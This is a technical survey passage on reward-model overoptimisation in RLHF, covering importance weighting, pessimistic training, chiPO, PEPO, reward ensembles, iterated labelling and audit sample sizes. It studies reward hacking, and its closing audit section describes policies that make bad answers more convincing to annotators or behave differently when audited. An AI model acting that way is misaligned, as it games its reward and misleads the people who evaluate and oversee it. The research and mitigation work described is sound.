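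Ackermann and colleagues applied importance weighting to RLHF and called the method off-policy corrected reward modelling. As the first section described, they argue that a misspecified reward model generally stops being the best approximation once the policy moves, so the estimated direction of improvement is generally wrong from the second update onwards. A reward model fitted with these weights converges to the best approximation for the current policy as the number of labels grows, but they don't claim that the policy must then reach the optimum.

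They also bound the error of the weighted fit. If the loss on a pair is at most L_max and its weight is at most W, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the fit's loss under the current policy exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4W·R_N + W·L_max·√(2·ln(2/δ)/N)

where R_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class can fit random noise. Without a shift, the same bound holds with W = 1, so keeping the guarantee equally tight takes about W² times as many labels. If a response can become 1,000 times likelier, W can be a million. With the 278,496 pairs in their experiments, the second term alone is then about 5,000 times the largest possible loss.

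The method starts with ordinary RLHF. After the policy has trained on 100,000 of its own samples, the method computes the weight of every old pair, retrains the reward model on the weighted pairs, and continues training the policy. At each retraining, it also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the current policy, and resets the optimiser and the value function, a network that predicts reward during training. With three stages, the whole process took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for standard RLHF.

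The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the trained policy's response to the one in the dataset.

| Task and policy | Standard RLHF | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

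Only the first row averages several random seeds. The method also helped when GPT-4.1 Nano replaced the gold model as both annotator and judge, raising the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

### What caused the improvement?

The weights in these experiments were almost equal. Ackermann and colleagues used relative ratios with α = 0.9 and raised them to the power 0.001. That power alone turns a ratio of a million into about 1.014, and because relative ratios can't exceed 10, no weight could exceed 1.0023. A pair would lose a tenth of its weight only if it became about 10⁴⁵ times less likely. For the policy that gives B half the time, such weights would leave B with 0.1% of the total, the same as without weighting.

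They acknowledge that flattening the weights lowers variance but brings back some bias. However, they flattened the weights so much that the reward models they trained should be close to unweighted ones, so the argument about convergence no longer applies to those models.

Their ablation on summaries with Pythia 1B separates some of the other changes.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 59.6% |
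| With resets only | 60.0% |
| With the moved KL reference only | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained by the full method. The remaining 4.2 points may come from retraining the reward model rather than from the weights, and no run retrained it with equal weights to separate the two. A retrained reward model may make different mistakes from the first one, which could help a policy that has learned to exploit the old mistakes. Each figure also comes from a single seed, and win rates in the main experiment varied by two to three points between seeds.

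A separate test varied the power η, using two stages and no relative ratios. Win rates were 74.3% at η = 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for standard RLHF. Stronger weighting brought no clear benefit, and the test did not include η = 0.

The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a small demonstration with two-dimensional actions, where Ackermann and colleagues used unflattened ratios. Standard RLHF stopped improving, while the corrected version came close to the best policy in three stages. Importance weighting should work in this setting, because the reward model, a network with only four hidden units, was too simple for a true reward with many peaks, and the initial policy already covered the whole action space.

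In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that moving the KL reference during training leads to policies on which the reward model is more accurate, even though the reward model itself stays the same. They argue that this happens because moving the reference favours flatter optima, where small changes to the policy barely affect its score.

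Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the correction again on summaries with Pythia 1B, using a different reinforcement learning algorithm. It raised the final win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%, though the second figure comes from one seed. But the uncorrected runs peaked at an average of 55.8% before collapsing, so stopping them then would have achieved nearly as much. It is also unclear which version of the correction they tested, because they describe it as retraining on the current policy's responses, whereas the original method reuses the old responses.

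### When the probabilities are unknown

To compute exact weights, a developer needs the probability that the original policy gave to each labelled response. These probabilities may be unavailable if the responses came from people or from another company's model. The developer could estimate each distribution separately and divide, but according to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (2007), this tends to work poorly because estimating a density is hard. Direct methods estimate the ratio without estimating either density.

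A common way to estimate the density ratio is the classifier method from the fourth section. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of responses from the two sources, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that a response came from the new policy. This works well when the sources overlap, but when they don't, p is close to 1 and a tiny error in p changes the ratio a great deal. For example, increasing p from 0.999 to 0.9995 raises the ratio from 999 to 1,999.

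*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes telescoping estimation as a way to estimate the density ratio between two distributions when the KL divergence between them is large. The method introduces intermediate distributions, estimates the ratio for each step, and multiplies the results. Saved versions of the policy could supply the intermediate distributions, but the errors multiply too. If ten estimates are each 10% too high, the final ratio is about 2.6 times the true value.

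Most theory also assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), which aims to estimate unbounded ratios.

The density ratio for the exact KL-penalised policy from the fifth section is exp(r̂/β)/Z, so it doesn't need to be estimated. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this to treat reward modelling as a prediction problem with exponential weights. With β = 0.1, a response gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores 1 point lower.

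Reweighting can also help train one reward model for several policies. *Beyond IPS* (2026) does this for an advertising system that didn't record the probabilities of its past choices. It runs every candidate policy on the logged situations and estimates how much more likely each logged event is under a mixture of the candidates than under the policy that produced the log. It then uses these estimates as weights when training the shared reward model.

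## Can training avoid responses the data do not cover?

Training can avoid responses the data do not cover by scoring each policy with the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels. Regret then depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, regardless of which policy training produces. The exact procedure requires too much computation for language models, and the substitutes that require less lose part of its guarantee.

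### The worst reward that fits the labels

Ordinary RLHF keeps only the reward function that best fits the labels. Many others usually fit almost as well, but they can give very different scores to responses that annotators rarely saw. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) use these differences to make training cautious, an approach known as pessimism.

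One method collects every reward function in the class that makes the recorded choices nearly as probable as the best-fitting function does. It scores each policy by the lowest average reward it earns under any of these functions, relative to a baseline such as the reference policy, and picks the policy with the highest score.

The method needs a baseline because comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward (see the first section). Without one, the worst case would mostly depend on how low the class allows rewards to go.

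In the two-response example from the second section, the reference policy gives B one time in a thousand and otherwise gives A, which is worth 0.5. With 100 labelled pairs, there is an 82% chance that none includes B. In that case, the labels are consistent with any value for B between 0 and 1. A policy that gives B with probability q beats the reference policy by (q − 0.001) · (r(B) − 0.5), which in the worst case is −0.5 · |q − 0.001|. The method chooses q = 0.001 because that gives the best worst case, so it stays at the reference policy. If B is worth 1, always giving B would score about 0.5 higher.

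### Why only the comparison policy needs coverage

Write G(π; r) for the amount by which a policy π beats the baseline when r is the reward, and G_low(π) for the smallest such amount over the set. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest G_low, and suppose the true reward r* is in the set. For any comparison policy π_c,

J(π_c) − J(π̂) = G(π_c; r*) − G(π̂; r*)

≤ G(π_c; r*) − G_low(π̂)

≤ G(π_c; r*) − G_low(π_c)

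The second line holds because the worst case over the set can't exceed the value under r*, and the third holds because π̂ has the highest score. The remaining term is the largest amount by which any function in the set underestimates the comparison policy's advantage over the baseline, and it does not involve π̂.

Every function in the set fits the labels, so its reward gaps on labelled pairs are close to the true ones. Let ξ be the largest mean squared difference between the two. If the reference policy wrote both responses in each pair and also serves as the baseline, the change-of-measure bound gives

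regret ≤ √(C(π_c)·ξ)

This guarantee holds under single-policy coverage. If the comparison policy is the baseline, regret is at most zero, so the pessimistic policy is never worse than the baseline.

A greedy policy, which maximises the best-fitting reward, has no such protection. Its regret also depends on its own coverage, as the regret split in the second section shows. A guarantee made in advance therefore needs all-policy coverage, which means a limit on C for every policy that training might produce. In the two-response example that limit is 1,000, even if the goal is only to match the reference policy.

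The χ² penalty from the fifth section is a special case of pessimism. Suppose the set contains every function whose mean squared difference from r̂ on the reference policy's responses is at most ε². The worst-case gain over the reference policy is then the predicted gain minus √((C − 1)·ε²), because a set this large includes a function that differs from r̂ exactly where the policy has moved. A smaller set allows a smaller penalty.

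But a small class may not contain the true reward, and then the second line of the proof no longer holds. In the example from the first section, where true reward peaks at 200 words and the class contains only straight lines, more labels shrink the set towards a single line. The pessimistic policy then becomes the greedy one and writes answers that are far too long.

### A greedy policy that more labels don't help

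In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) give an example in which greedy training keeps failing as the dataset grows. Rewards in the example are weighted sums of two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
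| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Of the n labels, n − 1 compare response 1 with response 2, and one compares response 2 with response 3. The Bradley-Terry model gives response 2 a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If response 2 wins, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and with many labels the greedy policy picks response 1, whose true reward is 1.0 lower than that of response 4. Extra comparisons of responses 1 and 2 give no information about the first feature, because both responses have it. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average regret is at least 0.1 for any n, and for large n it is about 0.27.

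The pessimistic method subtracts a penalty that grows when a policy differs from the baseline in features that the labelled pairs rarely varied. With response 3 as the baseline, responses 1 and 2 keep a large penalty however many labels there are. Response 4 differs from response 3 only in the second feature, which nearly every label measures, so as the number of labels n grows, its penalty shrinks and regret falls like 1/√n. Nobody labelled response 4, so its density ratio is infinite, but the assumption of linear rewards lets the method estimate its reward relative to response 3 from labels on other responses.

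### General reward functions

Zhan and colleagues extend the guarantee from linear rewards to general classes, including neural networks. If the class contains the true reward and all rewards lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ κ · √(C(π_c)·ln(M/δ)/N)

where N is the number of comparisons and M measures the size of the class. (Their own coverage coefficient is a ratio that can be much smaller than √C.) Under the Bradley-Terry model, κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R), which is about 5 when R = 1 and 150 when R = 5. The required number of labels grows with κ², so the wider range needs nearly 900 times as many. A response that is far better than its rival wins almost every comparison, which makes it hard to tell how much better it is.

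For agents that take many steps, the data must cover whole sequences of actions. This is much harder than covering each step, because density ratios can multiply across steps. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step isn't enough when annotators compare only whole sequences, and they give an example in which no number of labels reduces regret.

They also acknowledge that finding the best policy under the worst reward is computationally hard in general. According to *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), penalising each response by the largest disagreement between plausible reward functions is also intractable for general classes.

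### A supervised loss that acts as the penalty

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a version that developers can run. They replace the strict set with a trade-off, in which a reward function may lower a policy's score but pays for fitting the labels badly:

max over π, min over r, of η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r)

Here L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels, E_base is the average over baseline responses, and η sets how strong the pessimism is.

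If the class of reward functions is convex, swapping the maximum and the minimum leaves the solution unchanged. The best policy for a fixed r is then the KL-penalised policy π_r, for which r = β·ln(π_r/π_ref) + β·ln Z. Substituting this and dropping a constant leaves

min over r of L(r) − ηβ · E_base[ln π_r]

When r is written in terms of π_r, L(r) is the DPO loss from the seventh section. The other term is the usual supervised loss on the baseline responses, so the method is DPO plus imitation. Liu, Lu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline.

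They illustrate the effect with three responses, a, b and c, which have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single label that prefers a to b. DPO's loss is lowest whenever b has zero probability, so a policy that gives a and c half the time each minimises it. That policy's average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference policy. Adding the supervised term favours a high probability of a, so the optimal policy always gives a.

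In theory the method's regret grows like C/√N, which is worse than √(C/N), but again involves only the comparison policy's coverage.

The swap causes problems when the class isn't convex, as with neural networks. Huang, Zhan and colleagues, whose χ² guarantee appeared in the fifth section, show this with a variant of their example of a decent answer and two rare ones. Suppose the class contains only two reward functions, which disagree about which rare answer is worth 1 and which is worth 0, and no label includes either answer. Both functions fit the labels equally well, and the supervised term is the same for both because the two rare answers are equally likely under the reference policy. Training may therefore pick the wrong function and, with a small β, favour the worthless answer. If the class also contained the average of the two functions, which gives both rare answers a reward of 1/2,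 that average would have the lowest combined loss.

They add a second prompt and prove that, for any choice of β and η, the method's regret is at least of order 1/ln n with a fixed positive probability, where n is the number of labels. Going from 10,000 labels to a million reduces 1/ln n by only a third, but reduces 1/√n by 90%.

### χPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues propose an algorithm, χPO, that needs no convexity. Where DPO's implicit reward is β·ln w, with w = π/π_ref, χPO uses

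β · (w + ln w)

and clips the reward difference between the two responses in each pair. This corresponds to penalising χ² and KL divergence together. The χ² part supplies the pessimism, and the KL part keeps every probability above zero, which the formula requires.

Suppose the labels imply that one response deserves 1 point more than another, and the other response's probability stays the same. With β = 0.05, χPO makes the better response 18 times as likely as it was before training, while DPO makes it 485 million times as likely, as given in the fifth section.

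If β is tuned to the comparison policy π_c, χPO's regret is at most of order √(C(π_c)/n). The constant grows exponentially with the reward range, and the bound also depends on the size of the policy class. If β is chosen without knowing C(π_c), the bound becomes C(π_c)/√n. The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the ideal penalised policy and that the labelled responses were sampled from the reference policy.

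They compared the two algorithms on summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows win rates in percent, averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At their best settings, the algorithms are practically tied, since the standard errors are 1.3 and 2.1 points. A badly chosen β or overlong training harms χPO much less than DPO, although χPO's win rate also fell after four passes with β = 0.05. Some of this robustness may come simply from a larger penalty, because χPO adds a χ² term to DPO's KL term at the same β.

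### When other models wrote the responses

When the labelled responses came from other companies' models, a penalty for moving away from π_ref no longer measures coverage, and developers lack the probabilities needed to correct it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with a method called PEPO.

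PEPO splits the labels into L parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each, with a small adjustment that makes the estimated reward gaps more cautious. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the L policies gives it, after a correction for each policy's scale. For example, suppose the correction is ignored and there are two policies, one giving responses A and B 50% each and the other giving A 99% and B 1%. The minimums are 50% for A and 1% for B, so the combined policy gives B about 2% of the time. A simple average would give it 25.5%.

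PEPO does not need to compute these probabilities for every possible response. It draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with probability equal to the response's lowest probability under any of the policies, divided by its probability under the policy it was drawn from. In the example, it takes about two draws on average to get an accepted response, and it takes more when the policies disagree more.

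The regret bound again depends on the comparison policy's coverage, and it requires no knowledge of C or of the data's source. But it applies only to the tabular case, where the method learns about each prompt and response separately, and the required number of labels grows with the square of the number of possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. The theorem also requires 35 policies at 95% confidence for a problem with ten prompts and ten responses, while the experiments worked best with two or three.

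Those experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from many models, including GPT-4. DPO's win rates rose for a few epochs and then dropped, whereas PEPO's levelled off once L was large enough. The table shows each method's win rate against the starting model, in percent, at its best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
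| Mistral 7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

These runs applied the minimum to each token instead of the whole response. That is faster, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Increasing L further made results worse for two of the models, because each policy was then trained on fewer labels. The policies also start from the same model, so they may still agree on a response that none of their labels cover.

### Ensembles of reward models

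In practice, developers most often replace the set of plausible rewards with an ensemble, a handful of reward models trained with different random seeds or data. They can then train the policy to maximise the lowest of the models' scores, or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports early tests with a gold reward model. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, both cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, while the plain average overoptimised when 25% of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. They did at least as well as a single reward model at every penalty strength.

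In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) were less optimistic. They found that a policy optimised against one reward model may not improve according to another trained on the same data. An ensemble can make use of this kind of disagreement. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both outperformed single models. But several kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the members made similar mistakes.

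Disagreement between reward models does not reveal an error they all share. Suppose three reward models share a tendency to score B at 1, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the three scores averages about 0.92, so B still beats A, which is worth 0.5. The individual errors would need a standard deviation of about 0.6 to bring B's lowest score down to A's level. The theory avoids this problem by covering every function that fits the labels, including ones that ordinary training would never find.

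Later work has mostly tried to make ensembles more diverse or reduce the computation they need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring heads on one shared network, and reports that this reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model. It used three heads because earlier work had found no gain from four or five with a fixed amount of computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison of low-computation ensembles, which found that separate low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights) prevent reward hacking better than separate linear heads do. This fits the explanation in terms of shared errors, since models that differ only in their linear heads share almost all their weights. *UMM-RM* also describes averaging the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions, which makes the resulting model more reliable on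 unfamiliar data.

### Does early caution make later training worse?

Developers may train conservatively on old labels and then continue with reinforcement learning. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative training in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, then optimised each version on school maths problems against the average score of three smaller reward models.

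| DPO's β | Hacking damage | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

They also measured how far responses lay from the centre of the reward models' training data, using the models' internal representation. This distance fell from 0.175 with the lowest β to 0.163 with the highest, so the responses were closer to familiar data even though disagreement rose.

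The experiment is too weak to establish either result. It reports no repeated seeds or error bars. Three numbers in random order would rise steadily one time in six, so the reported significance level of p < 0.05 can't be right.

The damage measure is also unreliable. It divides the reward model's score and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and adds up only the positive differences. In the run with the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million. The most likely cause is a starting accuracy of zero, which would leave only a tiny constant in the denominator. Any later correct answers would then produce a huge negative difference, which the measure leaves out, so the run could appear almost free of hacking whatever the reward model's score did. By Sahoo and colleagues' definition, a negative difference means that accuracy grew proportionally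 more than the score, which contradicts their interpretation of the mostly negative differences as a sign that the reward models overestimate performance.

Increasing β made the first stage more conservative but also raised the penalty in the second, so the runs differed in both stages. The distance measurements come from before the second stage and the disagreement figures from during it, so they may describe quite different responses. Even if they described the same responses, a response near the centre of the data might have no similar examples nearby.

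Sahoo and colleagues say the effect occurs because conservative training makes the model's responses less varied. But the entropy of its outputs, a measure of variety, was nearly the same (0.81 to 0.82) for all three values of β. They also state a proposition that entropy falls as β rises, but their proof in the appendix ends with entropy rising. They acknowledge that three values of β and one model family are too few to generalise from.

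Even a sound replication would not contradict the theory of pessimism. The guarantees in this section apply only to the policy that pessimistic training itself produces, and the second stage maximised the ensemble's average score without accounting for disagreement among its members.

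## What do new labels from the current policy buy?

Developers can use new labels on a policy's own responses to train a better reward model for the next round of optimisation, or to measure how good a finished policy is. In experiments, retraining the reward model reduces overoptimisation but does not eliminate it. Measuring a policy is simpler, since 738 labels are enough to estimate its average true reward to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, however far it has moved from the reference policy.

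### How retraining resets the density ratio

In the two-response example, 100 labelled pairs from the reference policy will probably not include the overrated response B. If the developer stops optimisation once the policy gives B 10% of the time and labels 100 pairs from that policy, B will almost certainly appear. ε² and the density ratio are then defined over the new policy's responses. A policy that always gives B has C = 10 relative to the new policy, compared with 1,000 relative to the reference policy, so the worst-case error is 3.2ε instead of 32ε.

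Three rounds that each make B up to ten times as likely could produce the full change in policy without C exceeding 10. But ε changes too, because the old reward model's mean squared error is 0.1 on the new policy's responses, a hundred times what it was at the start. The new labels help only if retraining reduces that error.

The developer also has to stop before the policy always gives B. After that, every pair of its responses compares B with itself, so the labels can't show whether A is better. Comparing a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy avoids this problem.

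Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit of several rounds. Splitting a distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, gives

k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

so k rounds add βd ln k to the gold score. The prediction assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that distances, measured as √KL, add up across rounds. With the seventh section's made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, a distance of 10 gives a gold score of 5.4 in one round, 6.8 in two and 8.2 in four. Retraining does nothing about losses that α already reflects, such as those from ordinary noise in the scores.

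Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short. With more than about 80 rounds in this example, the policy would move so little in each round that the curve predicts an impossible gain.

### Fresh samples without fresh labels

Researchers often call training "online" if it uses new samples from the current policy, even when only a fixed reward model scores them. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that such samples reduce the coverage needed from the old labels. It compares ordinary RLHF, which samples from the policy during training, with DPO, which uses only the labelled responses.

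Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time, both with a true reward of 0, and never gives a third. With β = 0.1, DPO might produce a policy whose implicit rewards for the first two are 0.01 too low. The policy gives each of them 45% of the time, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which no annotator has seen. The training error ε² is only 0.0001, but the policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

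RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so the third response would incur a huge penalty. The policy that maximises RLHF's penalised objective must do at least as well on it as the reference policy, which limits its KL divergence from the reference to 1/β if scores lie between 0 and 1. RLHF therefore needs a bound on density ratios only for policies within that KL limit, whereas DPO needs one for every policy. In both cases, regret is at most of order M·ε, where M is the largest density ratio allowed.

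M can still be enormous under the weaker condition, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because it can grow exponentially with the KL divergence.

They also tested adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, the penalty raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. But unlabelled samples can't correct a reward model, which would give every new sample of B the same wrong score of 1.

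### Which labels to request

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, prove guarantees for training with new human labels. They assume that true reward is a weighted sum of p known features, but they don't require the old data to cover anything. If the developer collects labels in batches and chooses the pairs well, about κ²p²/τ² labels are enough for a regret of τ on reward minus the KL penalty, ignoring constants and logarithms. The constant κ, from the ninth section, is about 5 for a reward range of 1. With ten features and τ = 0.1, the developer would need about 250,000 labels.

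A hybrid version keeps the old labels and adds new ones that compare each response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. This is simpler, but its guarantee depends on how well the old and new labels together cover the difference between the best policy and the reference policy. Xiong and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 2 project similarly started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and added about 1.4 million new ones.

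Without good old data, the developer should label pairs that differ in ways the existing labels barely measure. If z is the difference between two responses' features, and Σ is the sum of z·zᵀ over the pairs already labelled (plus a small constant on the diagonal), the uncertainty about the pair is

u = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z)

In the ninth section's example with four responses, suppose 100 labels compare responses 1 and 2, and one compares responses 2 and 3. If we ignore the small constant, u is 0.1 for another comparison of responses 1 and 2, but 1 for a comparison of responses 1 and 4, which differ only in the neglected feature. Comparing responses 1 and 4 would also help decide between the greedy policy's choice and the best response.

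High uncertainty can't persist, because each label on an uncertain pair makes similar pairs less uncertain. With ten features, differences of length at most 1 and a diagonal constant of 1, u can exceed 0.5 for at most 228 labelled pairs. This is why the guarantee doesn't require the old data to be good.

Neural networks have no exact formula for u, so developers use substitutes such as disagreement within an ensemble. They also compare responses from different saved versions of the policy, or compare an ordinary response with the best of n. With a small budget, best-of-n pairs seem a good choice because they concentrate labels on the responses that the reward model rates highest and might overrate. It makes sense to keep some pairs random, because the members of an ensemble may all make the same mistake.

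### Results from repeated and joint training

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. After the first round, gold scores turned negative beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence. By the fourth round, they stayed positive beyond that point, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

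Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round, the pooled runs had four times as many labels as the runs that used only the newest, so part of the advantage may come from quantity. But the runs that used only the newest labels also avoided the collapse, with no more labels than in the first round. This is good evidence that it matters which policy wrote the labelled responses. A run with all 4,000 labels on the original policy's responses would have separated this effect from that of quantity more clearly, but none was done.

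Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model evidently doesn't repair a policy that an earlier reward model has damaged, partly because the policy's responses have become less varied. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that distances add up across rounds, as they would if each round continued from the last, so the successful runs don't test it directly.

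*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model throughout policy training. The labels come from task outcomes and from the reward model's agreement with itself, so no person has to label the new responses. The table compares a fixed reward model with a jointly trained one. Reward model accuracy is the share of steps the model judges correctly or, for coding, how well the unit tests it writes detect whether code is correct.

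| Task | Policy accuracy, fixed | Policy accuracy, joint | Reward model accuracy, fixed | Reward model accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 48.3% | 49.6% | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Text-based game | 51.1% | 55.6% | 47.0% | 52.4% |
| Coding (LiveBench) | 38.8% | 40.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 31.4% | 31.7% | 28.1% | 49.0% |

Joint training clearly improved the reward models, but its effect on the policies is less certain. The computer-use gain amounts to about three of 230 test tasks. In coding, much better unit tests barely improved the policy, perhaps because it also learned directly from task outcomes.

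### Can a benchmark replace new labels?

Public benchmarks are a cheaper way to check a reward model, but their responses come from models other than the current policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that RLHF applies the reward model only to the current policy's outputs, so benchmark accuracy may be misleading when those outputs differ from the benchmark's responses.

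*R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each of two language-model judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Benchmarks are more useful for best-of-n than for RLHF, although the evidence is mixed. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work found rank correlations of −0.4 to 0.4 between pairwise benchmarks such as RewardBench and best-of-n results. Another benchmark, RMB, did better, at 0 to 0.7. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its benchmark predicts best-of-n performance well, but that a good score is necessary and not sufficient for good RLHF performance. This difference is plausible, since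 reinforcement learning can move the policy much further than best-of-n does.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are. Liu and colleagues describe a finding that a more accurate reward model can train a policy less effectively if it gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores. *RewardBench 2* recommends applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe in one's own pipeline instead of using the finished model as is.

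### Auditing a finished policy

An audit doesn't need a reward model. The developer draws new prompts from those the policy will face, samples one response to each, and asks annotators to score it between 0 and 1. The responses come from the policy itself, so their average score estimates its true reward with no density ratio. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of labels needed for a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence is

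n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 0.05²) ≈ 738

If annotators instead compare each response with one from a fixed opponent, 738 comparisons estimate the win rate to within 5 percentage points. Neither kind of audit measures regret against the best possible policy, because nobody has that policy to audit.

The developer must not have used the audit labels for training or for choosing the policy. If the developer audits twenty saved versions and picks the one with the highest score, that score may be high by chance. Keeping all twenty estimates within 0.05 at once requires ln(2 · 20/0.05)/(2 · 0.05²), or about 1,340 labels per version. Each version generates its own responses, so the total is about 26,700. Choosing a version by its reward model score and then auditing only that version requires far fewer labels, 738 fresh ones.

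New prompts are usually worth more than extra responses to the same prompt. With ten responses to each of 74 prompts, the uncertainty from the choice of prompts alone could be as high as ±0.16. Tang and colleagues show that one response per prompt is best when all responses cost the same. If a new prompt costs eight times as much as another response, their rule gives four responses per prompt.

### What an audit misses

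An audit can easily miss rare disasters. If none of 738 responses is a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.4% at 95% confidence, since 0.996^738 is about 0.05. At that rate, a system that answers a million questions a day would fail about 4,000 times daily. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 labels with no failures.

The result also stops being valid when the policy or the prompts change. If an update changes the policy's responses by a total variation distance of 0.03, true reward can fall by up to 0.03, so the downside margin grows from 0.05 to 0.08. A change in prompts can lower it further. Suppose a policy averages 0.5 on coding questions and 0.94 on everything else. Its overall average is 0.90 if 10% of questions are about coding, but 0.72 if half are. A capable policy may also recognise an audit and behave differently during it.

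More labels don't correct the annotators' mistakes. Suppose 70% of a policy's responses are good, and annotators accept all of those but also 20% of the bad ones. As labels are added, the audited score converges on 0.76. If optimisation makes the bad responses more convincing, so that annotators accept 80% of them, the score rises to 0.94 even though still only 70% of responses are good. Retraining on the same annotators' labels rewards the policy for making bad responses more convincing. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The problem is worst for work that annotators can't check, such as a long proof or a large change to unfamiliar code.
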